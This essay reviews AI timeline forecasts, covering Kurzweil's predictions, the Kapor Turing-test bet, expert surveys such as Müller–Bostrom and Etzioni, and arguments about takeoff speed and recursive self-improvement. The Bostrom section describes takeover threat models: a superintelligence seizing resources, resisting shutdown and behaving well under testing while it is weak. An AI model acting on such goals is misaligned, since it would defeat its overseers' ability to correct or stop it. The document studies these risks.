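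Neither point removes the complexity brake. A short design can be very hard to work out from the finished organ, and success with some brain regions is not enough to predict how long the rest will take. AI Impacts thought that settling the dispute would require better measures of progress in neuroscience and a clearer idea of its relevance to AI.

Neuroscience has turned out to be less relevant than either side assumed. GPT-4 and Gemini, which Kurzweil cites in 2024 as steps towards general intelligence, are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, not copied from brain scans. He now stresses that such networks let people solve problems they don't understand. If that continues, a slowdown in neuroscience need not slow AI very much. But the success of these systems doesn't support his 2005 argument that the software would arrive because scientists had understood the brain. It is better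 evidence for the training route in his 2001 essay, where he also predicted that computers would be reading and modelling documents on their own by the 2010s.

### A Turing test by 2029 and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil recalls that a conference at Stanford discussed his 1999 prediction, and that attendees agreed machines would reach human-level intelligence but expected it to take a hundred years on average. In 2002 he made a bet with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur who thought no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

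Turing left many details of his game open, so the two men had to agree on their own rules. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out these rules, which require three human judges, three human participants (the "foils") and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent their life stories. No human taking part may have machine or genetic enhancements, so a judge can't use another AI to spot the computer.

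The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must conclude that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

The second test makes the bet harder for Kurzweil. If all three judges thought the computer was probably a person but ranked it last, it would pass the first test and fail the second. Turing's own prediction was for a much easier test, with only five minutes of questioning.

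Kurzweil wins the bet if any computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029, and he can call for a session earlier if he pays for it. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, chooses the judges and writes the detailed procedure. A session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

Kurzweil thinks a machine able to pass the Turing test would be far better than the best people in most fields, and would have to hide it. If it solved every mathematical problem instantly, for example, the judges would know it was a machine. This is plausible for skills that a typed conversation can reveal. In 2001, however, Kurzweil included moving through the world in his idea of human-level ability, and in the Science Friday interview he said his 2029 prediction covered both the Turing test and a computer that can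 do anything a person can. The bet does not test physical skills, so he could win it before HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, exists.

### Where 2045 comes from

The 2045 date depends on a comparison between the computing power that people manufacture each year and the power of all human brains. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, the argument runs as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
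2. The world will then be spending about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will provide at least 10¹⁷ × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶.
4. Kurzweil doesn't consider this a profound enough change to count as the Singularity.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so a year's new machines will provide 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
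6. That will be a profound and disruptive change in human capability, and he therefore dates the Singularity to 2045.

These figures require even faster growth than the formula in his appendix. An increase from 10²⁶ to 10³⁵ between about 2032 and 2045 means a doubling about every five months. Kurzweil allowed that production in the early 2030s might be as high as 10²⁹, which would require a doubling only every eight months. Under the formula, $1,000 buys only about 2 × 10²⁴ in 2045 and 10²⁶ in 2049.

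If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every sixteen months from the 2023 figure, it would reach about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045. With the same spending, the machines produced that year would have about a hundred times the capacity of all human brains, far less than a billion times. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes 10¹⁹ as the most one could hope for and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as much more likely. In that more likely range, the machines produced in 2045 would have less capacity than all human brains unless spending were much higher.

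The threshold is also arbitrary. Kurzweil doesn't explain why the change becomes profound at a billion times and not at a million or a trillion. Changing the threshold a thousandfold moves the date by six or seven years on his fast curve and by about thirteen at a steady sixteen months per doubling. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened, but finds it unclear why machines equal to all human brains in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. Kurzweil also counts only the machines made in a given year, although a comparison with living brains should include all the machines in use. AI Impacts considers this a minor gap because hardware doesn't last many years.

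The meaning of the 2045 date has changed since. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence a billion times by merging with AI. In his 2024 book, he expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, which would give the nonbiological part of their minds thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He expects minds to be many millions of times larger by 2045. A further thousandfold increase takes about thirteen years at the slower rate, so the smaller target roughly fits the slower trend, provided that the connections exist by the early 2030s, which cheaper computing cannot guarantee.

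### Linked brains, longer lives and lost jobs

Kurzweil uses the law of accelerating returns to predict a series of social changes, but most of them also require something that the price of computing does not measure.

| Predicted change | His timing | What it needs besides cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|
| Brains linked to the cloud | 2030s | Safe devices that exchange signals with very many neurons |
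| At least a year of life expectancy gained per year | 2029–2035 | Treatments for ageing and disease, tested in people |
| Clean energy for all needs | About 2034 | Solar and wind plants, storage and power grids |
| Rapid loss of existing jobs | From the 2020s | Capable software, and employers who adopt it |
| A government-backed minimum income | No date | Political decisions and taxes |

The link between brain and computer is the most important of these, because the merger, and therefore the Singularity as Kurzweil defines it, depends on it. He expects nanotechnology to connect the upper layers of the cortex to simulated neurons in the cloud. *Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that this would require a few million to a few tens of millions of channels. Falling computer prices would make the simulated neurons cheap, but engineers would still have to get signals in and out of living tissue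 without damaging it. To people who say they would never accept such a link, Kurzweil answers that twenty years ago nobody expected to carry a phone everywhere. The comparison is weak, because people can put a phone down and it doesn't have to work inside the brain.

Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineer the interfaces, so such AI would have to exist before people could merge with it. His reassurance that AI will be an extension of people and not a competitor doesn't apply to the period before they merge. He does write that failure to meet the challenges of these technologies would put human survival in question, and he gives an engineered pandemic and self-replicating machines as possible catastrophes.

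In the Science Friday interview, he estimated that medical progress currently gives people back about four months of life expectancy for every year they live. He predicted that it would give back a full year between 2029 and 2035, a point he calls *longevity escape velocity*. He doesn't promise immortality, since people could still die in accidents or from diseases without a cure. The gain would have to triple within five to eleven years, and in the interview he supported this with examples of computing in biology, not a series of measurements. He cited an AI system that predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins and Moderna's selection of its Covid vaccine in two days. These are good evidence that computers can shorten the design stage. But Moderna still had to test the vaccine in people, and a treatment for ageing would probably need longer trials because its main benefit takes years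 to appear.

Kurzweil's claims about energy show how easily an exponential trend can mislead. He said in 2024 that the energy from solar and wind was doubling every four years, so they would supply everything in about ten years. Ten years allows two and a half doublings, which would increase their output less than sixfold. The claim therefore holds only if solar and wind already supplied more than a sixth of the world's energy. That fraction is closer to their share of electricity than to their share of all energy.

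Job losses depend more directly on computing, since software that can do office work needs no advance in biology. Kurzweil expects many workers to suffer, mainly because the change will come so quickly. The railways took decades to eliminate old jobs, and he thinks AI will take much less time. He expects government programmes to provide a minimum income for people who can't work, and thinks the harder problem will then be finding satisfying work. He doesn't say how much the income would be or how governments would fund it.

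Kurzweil is optimistic in the long run because machines have destroyed jobs for two hundred years, and new ones have appeared that nobody could have predicted. By his figures, personal income per head in the United States is ten times what it was a century ago. But in the past, people moved into work that machines couldn't do. If a computer can do anything a person can by 2029, as he predicts, it will be able to do the new jobs too. People might still keep some work through comparative advantage, as Simon expected, but that does not guarantee a wage high enough to live on.

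## Polls of experts and the Müller–Bostrom survey (2006 to 2016)

Kurzweil based his dates on his own reading of a set of trends. Other forecasters surveyed groups of experts and reported the spread of answers. Michie had done this in 1972, but AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists no further poll until 2005. Researchers ran about ten from then until 2016, roughly half of them with fewer than forty participants. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey combined four groups whose answers differ enough that the overall figures can mislead.

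### The small polls

AI@50 was a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the summer workshop there that launched the field of AI. In a multiple-choice poll, participants voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose more than fifty years, 50 chose never, and 23 chose fifty years or less.

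These answers look very sceptical, but it is hard to know who gave them. Müller and Bostrom, who got the results from the organisers, say that the conference attracted many prominent researchers as well as some graduate students. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Muehlhauser thought that many voters were probably students and that some may have taken the question to include consciousness. Another vote at the conference supports his second point. Only 14% thought that we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, while 41% said "never" to simulating every aspect of intelligence. Some of the 41% were probably reacting to the word "every".

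Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, polled a much more hopeful group, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who aim directly at artificial general intelligence. The median years by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching each milestone were 2030 for passing third-grade exams, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality research.

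The participants disagreed about the order of these milestones. One thought that better language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without having a child's intelligence. Others thought Nobel-level science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to fake human failings. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary, adds that four participants put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, whoever built the first machine to pass the Turing test.

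Most participants also thought that an extra $100 billion a year would make little difference. Goertzel and colleagues considered this answer sincere because the participants stood to receive the money. The figures are slightly unreliable, though, because a typing error sometimes changed the $100 billion to $1 billion, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. AI Impacts also expects people at such a conference to be unusually optimistic about dates.

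For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 questionnaires at a conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. They asked when machines would be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom called this an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised readers to treat the results with great caution.

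They also asked how likely IBM's Watson was to beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. One result is too little to judge the participants by, but this was the poll's only forecast that anyone could check soon.

All of these questions were about the future, whereas the economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. Except in fields where machines had already passed human level, almost everyone said less than 10%. AI Impacts points out that at 10% every twenty years, the whole distance would take two centuries, which is far longer than the other polls suggest. Specialists know more about their field's past than its future, but Hanson's sample was tiny, and the calculation assumes that progress will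 not speed up.

### Four groups and four questions

Müller and Bostrom wanted a new survey because earlier samples were small and came from particular groups. They also wanted to see whether opinions changed over time, so they kept their questions close to earlier ones. They defined HLMI by what a machine can do, and chose the name to avoid terms they thought were tied to rival camps, including even "artificial intelligence" and "cognitive system". Sandberg and Bostrom had already used the abbreviation in 2011 for "human-level machine intelligence". A machine that matched people at every cognitive task but had no body would meet the 2011 definition. Whether it met Müller and Bostrom's, which requires a machine to carry out "most human professions", would depend on how many professions are physical.

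Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy.
- AGI: people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012. The great majority did technical work.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
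- TOP100: the hundred most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search. They were older than the average academic, and many were American.

The four groups had 549 members in total, and Müller and Bostrom counted 170 replies, or 31%. The replies probably came from fewer than 170 people, because some experts belonged to more than one group and Müller and Bostrom counted their replies once for each group. Computer science was the home discipline in 107 replies and philosophy in 20.

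The first question asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would take before they gave a date. Cognitive science came top with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks (40%) and large datasets (36%), which were later combined in the systems that transformed the field. *Whole brain emulation*, copying a brain in software, got 46% in the AGI group and 0% in TOP100. These preferences had no relevant correlation with the dates people gave.

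About thirty respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believed that should have answered "never" to every question about dates, yet only two people ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI. Perhaps the others meant that no single method would be enough, or perhaps they answered carelessly.

The second question asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% years for HLMI, and the third and fourth were about what would follow.

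### How the pooled median came to be 2040

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Across all four groups in the Müller–Bostrom survey, the median year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040. Only the AGI group had that median on its own, and the other three had medians of 2048 or 2050. The AGI group made up 20% of the people contacted but 42% of those who replied, because almost two thirds of its members answered.

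That explains why the pooled median is earlier than most of the group medians. It doesn't fully explain why the pooled median exactly matches the AGI group's, since 98 of the 170 replies came from other groups. The rest is probably due to people choosing round numbers. If many people in several groups answered 2040, the pooled median could also be 2040.

Averaging the four groups' medians, which gives each group equal weight, produces about 2047. The paper's abstract gives a range of 2040 to 2050, which is a better summary than 2040 alone. The seven-year difference between 2040 and 2047 is small compared with the disagreement between individuals: the years they gave for a 50% chance had a standard deviation of 153 years.

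The median for the most cited researchers (TOP100) is ten years later than the median for the AGI enthusiasts, but the means are almost identical, at 2072 for TOP100 and 2073 for the AGI group. A few people in the AGI group must have chosen very late years. AI Impacts obscures the difference in the medians by listing TOP100 at 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all the groups combined.

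The survey's median dates exclude respondents who answered "never". When asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 90% likely, 28 people gave that answer, so the median of 2075 comes from the other 142 or so. Counting the 28 as later than every named year would move the median from about the 71st of those answers to about the 85th, giving a later date. Müller and Bostrom nevertheless write that experts think AI will "very likely (with 90% probability)" reach overall human ability by 2075.

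On the third question, about the step from HLMI to superintelligence, the pooled medians were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. The AGI group again stood apart, with medians of 15% and 90%, compared with 10% and 60% for PT-AI, 5% and 55% for EETN, and 5% and 50% for TOP100. According to the abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, but the median TOP100 respondent gave this only a 50% chance.

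### The chance of catastrophe

The last question was about the overall long-run impact of HLMI on humanity. Respondents divided a total probability of 100% among five outcomes, and the table gives the average for each group.

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
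| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The two bad outcomes together averaged 31%, which Müller and Bostrom summarise as about one chance in three. The figure was 35% or 36% in the PT-AI and AGI groups, and about 20% among the Greek researchers and the most cited authors. The gap was proportionally wider for existential catastrophe alone, which averaged 18% and 24% in the first two groups and 6% and 8% in the other two. Weighting the four groups equally would lower the average chance of catastrophe from 18% to 14%. The mix of respondents therefore affects these estimates more than it affects the dates.

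Müller and Bostrom call PT-AI and AGI the "theoretical" groups and the others the "technical" ones. These labels fit badly, because they report that the great majority of the AGI group did technical work. A better explanation for the difference between the groups may be that people who go to a conference on general AI expect it to have large effects of every kind. The AGI group gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52%, compared with 28% for TOP100. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom had similarly found that many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes.

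These figures are means, so a few very pessimistic respondents could have produced them. That does not seem to have happened in TOP100, where more than half put at least 15% on the two bad outcomes together. The question asked about HLMI, although the paper presents the answers under the heading of superintelligence. Someone judging the likelihood of a "bad" outcome could therefore have been thinking of unemployment caused by machines no smarter than people.

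### Who refused, and who objected

People who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at the Thessaloniki conference, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and ignored the failure of all work in AI.

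Müller and Bostrom tested for this bias by personally emailing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urging them to reply. Three did. The one from PT-AI gave later years than that group's median, by more than half a century for a 50% chance of HLMI. The two from TOP100 gave earlier years than their group's median, averaging 2025 for a 50% chance and 2030 for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

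The test was weaker than this suggests, because the other 25 people ignored the personal email as well, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view would probably be among them. About 15 of the 29 TOP100 respondents gave 2050 or earlier as the year by which human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing. Since 71 of the hundred did not reply to the original survey, the number who would have said the same could be anywhere from about 15 to 86.

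Bias could also come from the choice of groups. In 2017 the blog Slate Star Codex accused the survey of oversampling "weird futurist conferences". AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect researchers who work on general AI to name early dates: optimists are more likely to enter the field, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. It adds that these researchers also have the most relevant expertise.

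Muehlhauser thought selection bias made such surveys of little use. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, includes a reply arguing that the bias is probably no more than a few decades and is known to make the dates too early, so they can serve as the earliest plausible ones. This is reasonable for bias from the choice of groups, since the AGI group did give the earliest years for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. It is less secure for bias from non-response, because two of the three people who replied late gave earlier years than their group's median.

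PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* collects respondents' optional remarks, many of which object to the questions. Tom Ziemke, who did not believe HLMI was possible, found it odd that the last two questions forced people like him to assume it would exist, and he doubted that anyone could interpret the answers. This problem affects the estimates of catastrophe more than the dates, because respondents who thought HLMI was impossible could tick "never" for a date.

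Other respondents disputed the definition. One pointed out that a collection of narrow programs, such as one for medical diagnosis and another for legal work, might do most professions without being generally intelligent. J. Mark Bishop took HLMI to require a single system that could do most professions at once, so he answered "never", even though he could imagine machines reaching that level in particular professions. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given very different dates. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, complained that the question about impact had no baseline, since a future with HLMI could be bad and still be better than the future without it.

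Müller and Bostrom said they had set out to measure opinion, but they also argued that researchers should study the impact of superintelligence before it was too late, since the experts thought superintelligence was likely within decades and quite possibly bad for humanity. They then made a more modest argument, that they knew of no compelling reason to think progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. This second argument does not depend on the survey, so bias in the sample does not weaken it.

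### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom's surveys gave a false picture of expert opinion. In March 2016 the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, sent a one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies. No respondent expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% answered "never".

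Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5% of the fellows' answers fell beyond that point. He published the results in September 2016 in an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked respondents about a threat, and Etzioni had not. Someone who expected a distant date could still be worried, as Russell was when he answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought the medians in his surveys put too little probability on late dates, and his book did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate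 change because they are more than 25 years away.

They also argued that the two sets of results were entirely consistent, which is largely right for the dates. Someone who held exactly the TOP100 medians would see an even chance of HLMI by 2050, and an even chance of superintelligence within thirty years of that. This person would have had to answer "more than 25 years" when Etzioni's 2016 survey asked about superintelligence. Someone who saw a 30% chance of it within 25 years would have had to give the same answer, because the survey didn't let respondents give probabilities.

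The "never" answers are harder to reconcile. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents chose "never", while only 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's did at the 50% mark, the closest comparison. Superintelligence is harder to reach than HLMI, which could explain some of the gap, but the AAAI fellows he surveyed may also have been more sceptical. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline goes too far in the other direction, because a person can expect something to happen eventually without thinking it inevitable.

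In his November 2016 response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should use data to assess claims about the risk of AI, and that his poll had supplied some. Two larger surveys of experts would have been more useful than either side's reading of 80 answers, and AI Impacts ran its first survey that year. On the question most like Müller and Bostrom's, AI Impacts' *Some Survey Results* gave a median 50% year of 2057, later than in any earlier poll that had asked for one.

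## Bostrom's argument about what follows human-level AI (2014 to 2026)

Müller and Bostrom told the researchers they invited to answer their 2012–13 questionnaire that the results would also go into a book Bostrom was writing. That book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014. It discusses the polls only in the last few pages of its first chapter. Bostrom concludes little more from them than that human-level machines have a sizeable chance of existing by the middle of the century, and that superintelligence might follow fairly soon afterwards. He thought this was enough to justify a closer look at the subject.

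Bostrom's main argument is about what happens after machines reach human-level intelligence, so it applies whether they do so in 2040 or 2140. A later date would give people longer to prepare and make that work less urgent. Several critics tried to show that the polls were biased, but this does little to weaken the argument. To refute it, a critic has to show that superintelligence would not follow from human-level AI, or that people would keep control of it if it did.

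### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter on the subject, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A government could see harm coming, pass laws and correct its mistakes during a takeoff that lasted decades, but only existing safeguards would help in one that lasted days. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he took moderate and fast ones very seriously.

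He writes the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. If a company doubles its research effort but the next improvement is twice as hard to find, the system improves at the same rate as before.

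Bostrom expected optimization power to rise in two stages. A promising system would first attract money and researchers, then become good enough to do most of the work of improving itself. He also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low at that point. There could be an *overhang*, a stock of fast computers or digitised text that a new system could use at once. Or one missing insight might have held the whole field back, and once somebody found it, a system would leap from below human level to far above.

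One contributor to *Superintelligence 6* thought this a weak case for a fast takeoff. Overhangs give a single boost, and researchers had probably used them up already. Steadily improving hardware helps every software project, so it doesn't explain why AI would take off. The idea that AI lacks a single insight also fits badly with its gradual progress over several decades. If these objections are right, the case for a fast takeoff depends almost entirely on how much the system's own work would speed up its improvement.

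### Proportional feedback and faster feedback

Let *I* stand for the system's ability. In the simplest case, the system supplies all the optimization power in proportion to its ability, and recalcitrance stays constant:

dI/dt = kI, so I = I₀e^(kt)

This is exponential growth, and each doubling takes the same time. Now suppose that greater ability also makes improvements easier to find, so that recalcitrance falls in proportion as ability rises. Ability then counts twice:

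dI/dt = kI², so I = I₀ ÷ (1 − kI₀t)

The denominator reaches zero when t = 1 ÷ (kI₀), and ability then becomes infinite. If improvements instead get harder quickly enough, growth might be proportional to the square root of ability, so the percentage growth rate would fall as the system improves. All three cases in the table start at an ability of 1, meaning human level, and initially grow at 50% a year.

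| Years after human level | Growth follows √I | Growth follows I | Growth follows I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | No finite value |

In the last column, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, so all the doublings fit into two years. No real machine could become infinitely able, so the model must fail before then. But any constant exponent above 1 also leads to infinite ability in a finite time, while any exponent below 1 makes each doubling take longer than the last. The first two cases are hard to tell apart after a year, although only one is slowing down.

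The equation leaves out the delay before an improvement increases research ability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay, since developers have to train, test and deploy each new system. With a fixed delay of even a week, growth at any moment depends on an earlier, finite level of ability, so the square law no longer produces an infinite value, though growth could still be extremely fast.

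### From takeoff to a single dominant power

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a project could get one depends on how fast the takeoff is. If a rival is six months behind and growth is proportional to ability, at the rate in the table, the leader stays 28% ahead. Under the square law, the leader is 50% ahead after a year and six times as able as the rival after 1.9 years. Bostrom therefore thought a fast takeoff would probably leave one project in front, a slow one would leave several competing, and a moderate one could go either way.

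The leader might then form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A lead does not have to end this way. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom argued that an AI might be much less restrained than human governments by factors such as doubt about winning and the difficulty of coordinating many officials.

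If ability instead spread through millions of people with linked brains, as Kurzweil expects, nobody would stay far ahead for long. That could happen only if the takeoff were fairly slow, because one lasting days or months would end before most people could get an implant.

If the dominant power were an AI, the outcome would depend on its goals. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make paper clips would have reasons, even without hating anyone, to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both would help it make more paper clips.

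The thesis shows only that a very intelligent machine could have such a goal. To conclude that one probably will, Bostrom also needs the premise that developers will find it hard to give machines the goals they intend. Developers can correct a system when it behaves badly, which is a reason for some optimism. But Bostrom argued that a sufficiently clever system would behave well while it was weak enough for people to correct, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of its goals. Merging people with machines, as Kurzweil predicts, would avoid much of the problem, but superhuman AI would have to come first, so somebody would still have to give that AI the right goals. People with enhanced minds could also have cruel goals.

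Bostrom also considers a world with several competing powers, where the main concern is income. If a machine can do a clerk's work for $2 an hour, no employer has a financial reason to pay a clerk more than that. Wages could fall below what people need to live on even as total income grew enormously, and nearly all of that income would go to whoever owned the machines, land and other capital. Someone with modest savings might become rich, while someone with only their labor to sell would depend on charity or the state. Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines would not settle who gets the income, because people could own their implants without owning the computers they connect to.

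In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that all of this has gone well. People control superintelligence, govern themselves sensibly and have every technology they could want, and he calls the result a *solved world*. He asks what they would do all day. Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem, because people could turn to leisure. But many leisure activities have a practical purpose too, and machines could serve it better. People would not need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brains. Robots might even raise children better than parents do.

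Bostrom thinks people could still enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. He therefore doesn't conclude that life would be empty. His question is broader than Kurzweil's worry about satisfying work because it also covers leisure. *Deep Utopia* assumes that people have already solved the problems that take up most of the 2014 book, so it isn't a prediction.

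### Chalmers, Thorstad and Hanson on the feedback

Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010):

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any person will follow.
3. If there is AI of that kind, AI as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse will follow.

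Chalmers makes each premise conditional on nothing preventing it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He supports the second by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI by a method they can improve, and that improving the method will produce machines more intelligent than humans. The third relies on the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. By "soon after" he means within decades, so his argument is compatible with what Bostrom calls a slow takeoff.

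The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances. Keeping up Moore's law, for example, took more than eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks, since a process can't go faster than its slowest essential part. If machines did 90% of research instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would be ten times faster, however clever the machines became.

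Both points make an explosion less certain, but neither rules it out. Unlike better chips, which did not produce more chip designers, better AI can do some of the research that produces the next AI, and a company can run as many copies as its computers can support. Improvements could get harder and still arrive faster if the supply of research grew faster than the difficulty. The bottleneck would also move if machines learned to do the remaining 10%. Thorstad's more modest claim, that Chalmers and Bostrom had not given enough evidence for such extraordinary growth, was fair when they wrote.

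Hanson, the economist who had asked AI experts about progress in their own subfields, doubts that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Innovation usually consists of many small improvements by many firms, which copy and trade with each other, so one project's clever machine would still be a small part of the economy. He does think change could be fast, and suggested in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) that an economy in which machines replaced human labor might double in size every few weeks. He therefore objects to the claim that a fast takeoff would produce a single dominant power. One reply is that AI companies keep their best methods secret and can give an improvement to every copy of a model at once, which could make a lead easier to keep than in most industries.

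### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Bostrom never gave a unit of intelligence, so nobody could measure the exponent in his equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more definite quantity, *algorithmic efficiency*. If efficiency doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, and most of his co-authors are at universities.

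They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when efficiency rises by 1%. Part of the effect is direct, because past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The rest goes through AI:

total feedback = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

This total has the same role as the exponent in the table above. If the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop through AI adds 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress slows unless companies keep adding researchers or computers. If the loop adds 0.7, the total is 1.1, and progress speeds up without those additions. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

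For a rough estimate, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more effort should eventually bring about 15% more efficiency.
2. About 15% more efficiency adds one point to a model's score on the index.
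3. Each extra point must therefore make research about 15% more productive to pay for the next point.

Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

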